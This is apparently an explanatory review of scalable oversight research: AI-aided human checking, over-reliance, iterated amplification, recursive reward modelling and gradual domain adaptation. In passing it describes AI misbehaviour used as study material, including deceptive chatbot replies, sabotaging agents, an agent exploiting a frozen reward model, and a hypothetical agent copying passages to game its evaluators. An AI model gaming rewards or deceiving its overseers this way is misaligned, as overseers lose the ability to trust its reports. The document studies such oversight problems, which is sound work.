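Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting a wrong answer from an AI when it would have been better to question it. People in this experiment adjusted only a little to the quality of the advice, adopting one of GPT-5-mini's suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion still scored 22.0%, because its second suggestion was sometimes correct, while those who rejected both suggestions scored 28.9%.

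Several differences might explain why the catch rate held up here and fell in the later experiment. Xu and colleagues used only questions on which the model was unsure, where its second suggestion may be right more often and its explanations may be less convincing. Their participants caught so few errors without help that the catch rate had less room to fall. Their assistant could also search the web. Shi and colleagues included confident errors, which may mislead people most. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is unclear.

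Offering people a correct alternative doesn't mean they will choose it, either. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right candidate on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both rates are lower than picking at random would give. People couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they can't have been following it. Perhaps Sonnet wrote more convincing rationales for the answers it favoured, or the same features of the question led both the model and the people to the wrong answer.

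In one of the deception questions, a chatbot told a user they were "statistically less likely" to develop an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. The answer key classifies that reply as deceptive, and all three people who answered without help agreed. Sonnet favoured the reading that the reply was truthful, though it also offered the correct one. Two of the three people who had Sonnet's help chose "not deceptive". The researchers picked this case from those where help had changed people's answers most, so it illustrates how help can mislead people without showing how often that happens.

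People can follow an AI's suggestion while doubting it. In another case, an AI trading agent reported to its manager that it had considered an insider tip. All three unaided people correctly judged the report honest. All three people helped by Sonnet followed its suggestion and called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided group. Sonnet's confidence on this question was low enough that a system for dividing work between AI and humans would have passed it to a human. That person would have reached the right answer alone but the wrong one with Sonnet's help.

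Xu and colleagues read through individual cases and found that suggestions helped most when they made the answer easier to verify, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. But on tedious tasks, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, people tended to take the suggestion as a shortcut, even when a careful person could have found the answer alone.

### Dividing a question into parts

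If complete answers invite copying, it might work better to have people help only with the parts an assistant can't settle. Xu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answer them. People helped with any subtask where the model's confidence fell below 80%. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer, so the results measure the whole process, not just the person's judgement.

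The accuracy of majority-vote answers rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that people could research online, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on extremely hard exam questions. But the question sets were tiny, and these gains correspond to two more correct answers out of 20, four out of 16, and two out of 11.

The biggest gain, on the long texts, probably has little to do with better checking. The model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so its answers mostly replaced theirs, and the final accuracy of 62.5% was exactly what GPT-5-mini achieved alone. The results on factual questions are more promising. The model passed nearly half of those subtasks to people, and the combination scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model alone.

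Dividing the questions about deception into subtasks failed completely. Unaided people answered 9 of the 17 yes-or-no questions correctly by majority vote. They got 13 right with two suggested answers and none with subtasks, though guessing would have got about half right. (The paper's introduction describes the subtask result as a gain of zero points, but its detailed results give an accuracy of zero.) The model had divided up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never made a subtask of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A checker who sees only the subtasks may therefore be unable to notice a problem with the conversation as a whole.

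Shi and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model had to explain how each subtask related to the original question, and the collapse didn't recur. On their deception questions, people with subtasks scored about the same (48.0%) as people without help (46.9%).

However, the new arrangement left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none blank. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, the prefilled answers all pointed to the same reply. These answers were mostly the model's single preference written out in steps, though they looked like separate considerations. All three people with help chose that reply, while all three unaided people had chosen the other, which the original user preferred.

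Subtasks can also lead people away from a correct AI answer. One question about a Danish film director required matching several birth years. Gemini answered it correctly, but the interface showed people only the subtasks. Three people each started from a different prefilled fact, and each chose a different wrong director.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results by showing people the material behind an AI's verdict but not the verdict itself. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate, and the researchers had 1,918 such sentences with trusted labels. They trained an AI fact-checker to break a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. Because the output always had this structure, they could show some parts and hide others.

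The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual people on 75.1%. To estimate its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did significantly better. The researchers focused on these sentences and compared ten separate groups of about 72 people, one unaided and the other nine each given a different form of help.

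Only one form of help significantly improved average accuracy on these sentences. People who saw the search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. Their retention rate was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided. Their catch rate was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the help at least did not noticeably lower it. On a test where half the AI's verdicts were wrong, those rates would raise accuracy from about 66% to about 72%. By the same calculation, both kinds of help in the experiment by Shi and colleagues would lower accuracy.

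Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised retention further, to between 84% and 86%. But people then did significantly worse than the unaided group when the AI was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. A verdict shown with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered the catch rate slightly, though this could be chance. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI picking out the relevant passages.

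One group saw two complete sets of arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which resembles a debate with a single round. This group didn't over-rely on the AI, but didn't benefit from it either. They may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. They summarize earlier experiments as showing that debate helps human judges only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

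Quotations probably help because they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The person still has to decide what they show. This also makes the result harder to interpret, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was wrong, but the evidence behind some wrong verdicts may have been good. People who saw wrong or irrelevant evidence might have done worse. The researchers trained their assistant to find useful quotations and didn't test one that selects quotations to mislead.

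Other studies have reached similar conclusions. In a 2023 study of fact-checking, Si and colleagues found that giving people retrieved sources avoided the over-reliance that explanations produced. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people depend less on AI advice if they have to make a decision before seeing it. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both ideas on safety tasks, particularly where the AI is confidently wrong. It is far from clear that evidence will work as well there, because a quotation can often settle when a film came out, while deciding whether an agent is deceiving someone may require seeing the whole exchange.

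### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer can have people check only the sentences where the AI is less confident. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when people voted unaided and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

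This is the clearest case in these experiments of AI help producing better verdicts than either people or the AI could reach alone. Some of the improvement may have other causes. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. They also let earlier participants join the final round, and those people may have improved through practice.

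The method relies on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. On their three deception datasets, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which conversations needed a human. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even with the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. A perfect rule would have gained more than ten points, so there were useful human answers that the methods failed to pick out.

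### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Average accuracy doesn't show which tasks become checkable and which stop being checkable. The following figures from Shi and colleagues are for the questions they held back for testing.

| Task | Unaided | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When law or medicine treats groups differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
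| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| Which reply a user preferred | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Whether a robot should carry out a task | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Whether an agent sabotaged its task | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% |

With a required accuracy of 65%, both kinds of help bring the questions about differential treatment and sabotage into the checkable range, but candidate answers push the factual questions out of it. That loss is probably due more to the assistant than to candidate answers in general, because the questions needed a web search and the assistant couldn't do one. The gain on differential treatment is large but based on 58 questions, and only 13 people supplied the unaided answers across the whole dataset. Neither kind of help brings the deception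 questions close to the threshold.

A threshold for overall accuracy can also hide a drop in how many unsafe plans reviewers catch. Accuracy on the robot questions stays inside the range in all three columns. But if a company required its reviewers to refuse at least 85% of unsafe plans, unaided people would meet the standard and people with either kind of help would fail it, one group narrowly and the other clearly. A developer who wants to train the next assistant on aided verdicts therefore has to set a minimum catch rate as well as a minimum accuracy, since errors that reviewers miss at one step can enter the training data for the next.

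### Practised and expert checkers

An assistant's effect also changes as the checker improves. Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of people after they had gained experience with fact-checking. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, the search results and quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were without help.

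An assistant that extends what a beginner can check may narrow what someone with more practice can check. Developers who measure the benefit once and assume it will last could keep an assistant that has become harmful. Giving people more time doesn't reliably solve this, because Shi and colleagues found that help often made people take much longer without making them more accurate.

All three teams recruited their checkers online and didn't require expertise in the subject. Xu and colleagues note that specialists might get very different results, especially on advanced science questions. Specialists could be better at rejecting bad suggestions and using good ones. But they also catch more errors without help, so their accuracy could fall further if they start to defer. The results from the practised fact-checkers tend to support the second possibility, but a few hours of rating sentences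 is much less experience than a career in chemistry or software security.

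## How would the range of checkable tasks be extended step by step?

The experiments with AI help each measured how well people judged with a given assistant. To extend the checkable range repeatedly, developers would also have to turn those aided judgements into a better assistant, and then show that it helps people judge something harder. The procedure would go like this:

1. Set a required accuracy and a minimum catch rate, and find the tasks on which unaided people meet both. Call this range C₀.
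2. Collect people's judgements on tasks in C₀ and use them to train an assistant, A₁.
3. Give people A₁ and test them on slightly harder tasks. Add the tasks on which they meet the standard to form a new range, C₁.
4. Collect the aided judgements on C₁ and use them to train the next assistant, A₂.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each new assistant until another round no longer extends the range, which is a stall.

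Suppose a company's reviewers can reliably check programs of up to 200 lines. The company trains an assistant on their reviews, and with its help they can check 400 lines. It then trains a second assistant on the new reviews, and with that one they can check 800. If every step doubled the length, thirteen steps would take them past a million lines, a length that Burns and colleagues thought no human could review. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody knows how large real steps would be or whether they would stay the same size.

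### What each step has to establish

Mathematicians use a similar pattern, called induction, to prove that something is true of every whole number. They show that it is true of the first number, and that whenever it is true of one number it is also true of the next. Here, the starting point is that unaided people judge reliably on C₀. The induction hypothesis is that the checker is reliable at step k. The induction step is to show that an assistant trained on the checker's judgements makes the checker reliable at step k + 1. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) draws the same comparison, which holds provided that each round of training produces a system that behaves as intended and that errors don't keep growing from step to step.

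In a proof by induction, a mathematician proves the link between one number and the next once, for all numbers. Nobody has such a proof for AI assistants, so developers would have to test the link again at every step. One good result isn't enough, since the quotations that helped the fact-checkers as beginners made no clear difference once they had experience.

At each step, developers would have to show that people using the current assistant meet the required accuracy and catch rate on the harder tasks. To do this, they would need a sample of those tasks with answers established by a slower or more expensive method, such as a week of specialist review. Developers would also have to retest the older tasks, because a new assistant can make some of them uncheckable.

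Even if the aided judgements are good, training has to pass that quality on to the next assistant, which must then give useful help on tasks harder than any in its training data.

### Who labels the harder tasks?

"Use each model to supervise the next" can describe two different procedures. In the one described above, which can be called re-checking, people judge the new tasks at every step, with better help each time. In the other, which can be called self-labelling, people label only the first set of tasks. The model trained on those labels then labels the harder tasks, and the next model learns from these pseudo-labels, which nobody checks.

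Distribution shift affects the assistant's help in re-checking and the label itself in self-labelling. A model that learned to find faults in 200-line programs may miss faults caused by two distant parts of a 400-line program interacting. With re-checking, a person still gives the verdict, so the model's mistake becomes a wrong label only if that person fails to correct it. With self-labelling, the mistake goes straight into the next model's training data.

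Evidence that one procedure works is therefore weak evidence that the other does. If self-labelling works on a task, the model generalized well, but people may still be unable to judge the results. When re-checking works, people can judge the harder tasks with help, but the model might have failed without their judgments.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the self-labelling approach in *EnsemW2S*. They train several weak models on data with human-level labels, combine the models' predictions token by token, and use the combined predictions to supervise a stronger model on harder data. The stronger model improved, including on data unlike its training data.

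Models can take over the checking as well as the labelling. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse "nested scalable oversight", in which a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. In their analysis, the chain succeeds only if every step does. They ran experiments only on single steps, in games such as a debate or a search for hidden faults in code, and calculated the results for longer chains from those.

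### Amplification and reachability

The idea behind re-checking goes back at least to 2016, when Paul Christiano described the problem of capability amplification, which is to use a given system, A, to build a system, A⁺, that gives better answers. A⁺ can be far slower than A or use far more computation.

In his example, someone asks A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A can't answer. A person can still work it out by asking A other questions. They ask how to measure solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. They then ask how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. A⁺, which is the person and A working together, can therefore answer a question that A couldn't answer alone.

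Judging an answer can work the same way, because "Is this answer correct?" is also a question. A reviewer who can't tell whether a long program is safe may be able to ask an assistant about each part and combine the replies.

To describe how far repeated amplification could go, Christiano introduced the idea of reachability. A system C is reachable from A if there is a chain of systems A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ that starts at A and ends at C, with

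Aᵢ⁺ ⪰ Aᵢ₊₁ for every i from 0 to n − 1

The symbol ⪰ means that people would be at least as happy with the first system as with the second in any situation they expect to arise. So each system in the chain can be no better than the amplified version of the one before it.

A system in the chain can be worse than that amplified version, which is useful because a model trained to imitate A⁺ will usually fall somewhat short of it. Progress continues as long as amplification raises accuracy by more than training on the amplified answers lowers it. Suppose amplification raises accuracy on a set of questions from 70% to 80%, and a new model trained on the amplified answers scores 77%. The new model is still better than the old one, and amplifying it may raise accuracy above 80%.

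Ideally, every system would be reachable from one that does nothing, because people could then build up to any system from scratch. If some systems are not reachable, an obstruction separates them from the rest.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. An expert answers a question by choosing subquestions, giving each to a copy of the current model, X, and combining the replies. X then learns to predict the combined answer. At first X answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone and X can learn only what the expert can do unaided. As X improves, the expert can use it to answer harder questions, and X learns from those answers in turn.

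One of their test tasks shows how the range grows. X is given a table that links each of 64 items to a next item, and must find which item it reaches after following up to 63 links. The expert can look up one link at a time, which is enough to follow two or three links without help. Once X can do that too, the expert can use X's help to follow four to seven. For six links, the expert asks X where three links lead, then asks where three more lead from there. The next ranges are 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. The expert does nearly the same work each time, halving the number of links, asking X twice, and looking up one extra link if the number is odd.

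Across five tasks of this sort, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The method needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the expert per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, the "expert" in these experiments was a short computer program that always split the question sensibly and always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. They think people probably can, because teams often outperform individuals and copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than a team of people. Their example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system, where a person could ask copies of X about costs, risks and who would benefit,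 then weigh the answers.

The expert also produced little of the training data directly. To save the expert's time, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the expert chose subquestions and combined the replies. This imitator worked with X to produce the answers that X learned from. Iterated amplification is therefore somewhere between re-checking and self-labelling, because models label the harder questions while the expert keeps supplying fresh examples of how to break questions down. The fresh examples are needed because X's replies change as it improves, so the imitator has to combine replies unlike those it has seen before, a problem known as distribution shift.

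The researchers also gradually increased the problem size from 8 items to 64, moving up whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. X and the imitator had produced those answers together, so this rule measured X's agreement with them, not whether they were correct. Here the researchers could compare X's answers with the true ones, and they found that accuracy fell slightly as questions needed more levels of subquestions. On a task that nobody can judge independently, a high agreement score could hide a shared mistake.

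*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a person working with the current model also inspects the model in training each time the training target changes. This would bring the procedure closer to re-checking, although the inspector still depends on help from the system under inspection.

### AlphaGo Zero and the missing referee

A similar loop has worked very well in the board game Go. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) explains how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to guess which move it would choose and to predict who would win. Before each move, it used these guesses to guide a 1,600-step search through possible continuations. The search chose better moves than the quick guess, so the program trained the guess to match the search. Better guesses then made the search stronger, which gave the guess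 a better target to match. The quick guess plays the role of X, and the search plays the role of the expert with copies of X.

The analogy fails because the rules of Go determine who wins. As one reader pointed out in the discussion of Christiano's post, a simulated game has a winner even if both players move at random. The program's judgements can be checked against that result, but a model that answers questions about transport policy by consulting copies of itself has no such check. Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference between their method, iterated amplification, and programs of this type. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how a person splits up questions and combines the replies.

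AlphaGo Zero improved enormously by learning from a slower, amplified version of itself, but the rules of Go determined who won each game. It therefore doesn't show that a system would improve in the intended direction without such an external check. The analogy is closer for mathematical proofs, where the proof checker Lean can reject a false step, than for transport policy, which has no comparable checker.

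Another participant in the discussion was more worried about the training half of the loop and thought it was the hardest part to make safe. Even if the expert and the copies of X give good answers together, a model trained on those answers may learn something other than what they intended.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues apply the stepwise idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A user first trains agent A₁ with ordinary feedback. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge what agent Aₖ does, and the user's feedback trains the reward model for Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ might summarize a long output, provide background information, or solve part of the problem. This is re-checking, since the user gives feedback at every step, but the user does a smaller share of the evaluation each time.

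One example is training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every attempt in full would take the user far too long, but other agents could summarise the plot, correct the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train agents to do them in the ordinary way and then use their reports to judge the novel.

This can continue only if helping to judge Aₖ's work is simpler than doing the work. Leike and colleagues expect this to be true of many tasks, but they say that judging a yes-or-no answer may be no easier than producing it. They think the advantage returns if the system also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to write.

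The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If they report on plot, grammar, characters and prose but none of them checks for copied passages, the novelist can earn high scores by copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions.

Distribution shift affects the reward model as well as the helper agents. A reward model is usually reliable only on the kind of behaviour it learned from, and the agent's behaviour changes during training. Leike and colleagues describe an earlier Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training. They also think it may be better to train all the agents together than one after another,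 so that each helper practises on the kind of work it will have to judge.

### Summarising a book in parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried the stepwise approach on a realistic task. They trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels averaging over 100,000 words. The people who gave feedback during training hadn't read the books.

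A simple program cut each book into short passages. People wrote summaries of some passages and chose the better of two machine-written summaries for others, and the model learned from both. The researchers then joined several of the model's summaries and had people write and compare summaries of the combined text. The model learned from these too, and the process could repeat until it produced a summary of the whole book. The researchers aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each level, so three levels would reduce 100,000 words to between 100 and 800.

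The AI assistance here is the lower summaries, which let someone judge a summary of a long stretch of the book after reading only a short text. The researchers estimate that having people read whole books to collect the data would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

They trained on the opening passages until the summaries looked reasonable, then added the first combined summary, and later the whole book, without setting a fixed accuracy for moving up a level. They started at the bottom because each retraining slightly changed the model's passage summaries, so the next level had to work from text unlike its training data. This distribution shift was stronger at higher levels. The researchers didn't measure it systematically, but they generally found that further training on passages also improved the summaries one level up.

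Judging the final summaries required people to read the books. The researchers paid two people to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training, and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Human-written summaries were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level because they contained errors from all the levels below.

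The higher levels of training seem to have added little. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level, and the last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Much of the progress from passages to books therefore came from generalization rather than from people checking each new level. Generalization was probably easier here than it would be elsewhere, because every level involved the same task, summarising a text, whereas checking a large program involves more than checking each of its parts.

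People also judged each summary only against the text directly below it, not against the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to tell, and it reported a marriage proposal. A person judging the next level's summary would see only that report, and would have good reason to prefer a summary that mentioned the proposal.

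### Combining aided judgements with generalization

If extending the range of checkable tasks relies partly on generalization anyway, developers could plan for it. In December 2023 Leike, then at OpenAI, discussed how to do this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one version, people use AI help to compare outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train their most capable model as a reward model. They rely on weak-to-strong generalization to overcome the mistakes that remain in the comparisons.

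Developers could also use one method to test the other. For instance, they could train a system with a reward model that relies on weak-to-strong generalization, then see whether people who use the system as an assistant find problems in its behaviour. Leike preferred uses like this to trusting generalization on tasks nobody can evaluate, which he called a "leap of faith".

He thought developers might need two or three steps of recursive reward modelling to reach his goal, which was to supervise models with up to four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He based this estimate partly on OpenAI's work with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. On the tasks that its users submitted, the gap between what OpenAI's workers could write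 and what they could judge corresponded to roughly two or three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

Leike was more cautious when he added up the possible gains. Simple weak-to-strong generalization might supply one order of magnitude, and the relative ease of judging might supply at least one or two more. That would leave one or two for scalable oversight and other methods. He called his 2023 figure of four orders of magnitude a "rough educated guess with sizeable error bars". Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so pretraining compute is now a worse measure of ability. Leike also pointed out that models have uneven skills. By the time a model outperforms human researchers at everything relevant, it may be far ahead of them at many things, and supervising it could take more than four orders of magnitude.

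### Laboratories' plans and practice in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the central step part of the company's strategy. The AI system helps people oversee it and is then trained on their feedback. That feedback should be as good as if people understood all the system's reasons for its output and could reflect on it without limit.

There is little evidence from practice that the steps work. In October 2025 Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The book experiment is arguably an exception, since Wu and colleagues regard it as a form of both methods.

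*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that developers first automate experimental alignment research, where results are easier to check. They would then use the automated researchers to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual work, which people currently judge mostly by thinking about it.

Leike, now at Anthropic, described a partly similar transition in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Anthropic's model Claude was already writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour. To measure how well a model behaves, one AI agent tries to provoke it into misbehaving and another model judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best method available. In the longer term, he plans to build an automated researcher that matches people at alignment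 research and that they trust more than they trust themselves, then let it supervise much more capable systems. He expects this to happen through many small improvements, with researchers adapting their safeguards along the way.

The plan starts with alignment researchers re-checking the work of a human-level automated researcher, which they should be able to understand because it is in their own field. Once the automated researcher takes over, it would have to judge work that people may no longer understand. Leike writes that today's models aren't yet superhuman and that people can still read and understand their outputs. Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to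 improve.

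## Do many small shifts produce less error than one large shift?

Small steps keep each assistant close to tasks it has already learned, but each step can also add mistakes. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether anyone checks the labels along the way. In self-labelling, each model labels the training data for the next, with no further checking. The closest mathematical theory for this case is gradual domain adaptation. A domain is a population of examples, such as photographs from one decade, and adapting to a new domain means learning to label its examples without seeing any correct labels for them.

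### Yearbook photographs in order of date

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested the idea on Portraits, a collection of American high-school yearbook photographs. They trained a model to classify pupils as male or female, using 2,000 labelled photographs taken between 1905 and 1935. The model was right on about 98% of other photographs from those years, but on only 75% of 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973, presumably because hairstyles, clothes and cameras had changed.

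The researchers then had the model train on its own labels in two ways. In the one-leap version, it labelled the newest photographs, trained on those labels, and repeated this several times. In the stepwise version, it first labelled and trained on photographs from just after 1935, then moved on to slightly later ones, working through 14,000 unlabelled photographs before it reached the newest. At each step the researchers dropped the 10% of images on which the model was least confident, though the results were similar without this filter.

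They ran the same comparison on handwritten digits and on artificial data made of two drifting clouds of points. The labelled digits were rotated by at most 5 degrees, and the test digits by 55 to 60 degrees.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% | 47.7% |
| One leap | 76.9% | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| All unlabelled examples at once | 78.9% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
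| In steps | 83.8% | 87.9% | 98.8% |

On the digits, training in steps turned a nearly useless model into a fairly good one. The model needed the intermediate images in order, since one that trained on all of them at once reached only 38% accuracy. On the photographs the steps helped less, and accuracy still fell about 14 points from its original 98% by 1973.

### How a small shift can do no harm

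The theory explains this with a margin. If the examples are points on a sheet of paper and a straight line separates the two classes, the margin is the gap that training is meant to keep between the line and the nearest points. If every point starts at least one margin from the line and then moves by less than that, every point stays on the correct side and the old model still labels it correctly. A new model trained on those labels can then separate the points in their new positions with a full margin, so the process can repeat indefinitely.

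If the points move the whole distance at once, some or all may cross the line. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a model that is right on every example becomes wrong on every example after only two small shifts. Training the model on its own labels then doesn't help, because they are all wrong.

The steps work only if retraining moves the line. A model's predictions already match the labels it produced, so retraining on those labels need not move the line unless the training procedure also rewards keeping it away from the points. Regularization, which limits how freely a model can fit its data, provides that reward. Without regularization, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on the photographs and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits. Giving the model more examples hardly narrowed the gap. Turning the model's uncertain answers into definite labels also helped, for example by recording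 "70% likely to be a 4" as "4".

### The cost of each step

Kumar and colleagues put a ceiling on how much error one step can add. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the greatest distance that any example has to move between one domain and the next, and let 1/R be the margin. Then ρR is the shift as a fraction of the margin, and the result requires it to be less than 1. The quantity they bound is a loss, which is 1 for an example on the wrong side of the line, 0 for one that is right by a full margin, and in between for one that is right but too close. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the error rate. After one step,

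new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

Here α* is the lowest loss that any permitted model could achieve on the new domain. The sampling error comes from having only n examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

After T steps, provided the starting loss is at least α*, the ceiling becomes

final loss ≤ (2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error)

Suppose the tasks must shift by 1.5 margins in total, in equal steps, and unlabelled examples are unlimited, so the sampling error is zero.

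| Steps | Shift per step, in margins | Factor per step | Ceiling on final loss, as a multiple of starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.75 | 8 | 512 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 3.2 | 336 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.86 | 544 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2.35 | about 12,000 |

The theorem gives no guarantee for a single large shift, because that shift exceeds the margin. The upper bound on the final loss is half as large with three steps as with two, because smaller shifts cause fewer wrong labels. With more than three steps the bound rises again, because each step multiplies it by at least 2, however small the shift.

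Even in this example, three steps come out best only because the power T + 1 comes from rounding up a sum. Adding the one-step ceilings exactly, with α* as large as the starting loss, gives multiples of 73, 85, 152 and 292 for two, three, four and five steps, so the ceiling is slightly lower for two steps than for three. Under either calculation, the guarantee is very weak for many small shifts, and there is none for one large shift.

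These ceilings are also too high to be reassuring in practice. With a multiple of 256, a developer has to start with a loss below 0.04% to guarantee a final loss of at most 10%. If the initial loss is 1%, the ceiling is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the final loss.

A ceiling might be far above anything that really happens, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether the loss can grow exponentially, and found that it can. For any starting loss up to 25%, they can construct a sequence of small shifts along which the loss at least roughly doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%. With a starting loss of 1%, their formula gives a loss of at least 50% after fourteen steps, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. They think a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this without further assumptions about the data.

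That worst case has to be built on purpose, though, and error grows much less under other conditions. If the domain doesn't shift and the model keeps retraining on its own labels, the loss after T steps is at most T + 1 times the starting loss, so it grows at most linearly. If each class is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution), the clouds move slowly and stay far enough apart, and the first model is close to the best possible, then a version of self-training with unlimited unlabelled data recovers the best possible model at every step, so errors don't build up. Nobody knows which of these cases an AI assistant's tasks resemble.

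### A ceiling that adds instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, thought the exponential ceiling was too pessimistic, since other researchers had found that a fairly large number of steps helps. They assume that a small change in an example produces only a limited change in the model's output and in the loss. A model's loss on two neighbouring domains can then differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Each step adds something to the error but no longer multiplies what was there before:

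final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the starting error, Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, and n is the number of examples in each domain. O means that the formula leaves out constant factors, and Õ means that it leaves out logarithmic factors as well.

TΔ is the total length of the path from the first tasks to the last. T/√n is the error that builds up because each model learns from a limited sample of imperfect labels. The last term falls as T grows, because a model that has passed through more domains has seen more examples. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a longer treatment of the same theory, describes this as a basic trade-off in which extra steps add pseudo-label error but also add data.

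An invented example shows how there can be a best number of steps. Suppose the path length is fixed, each step adds 1 percentage point of error, and the shortage of data adds 16 points divided by the square root of the number of steps. The total error is then 17 points with one step, 1 × 4 + 16/2 = 12 with four, about 14.3 with nine, and 20 with sixteen, so four steps produce the least error.
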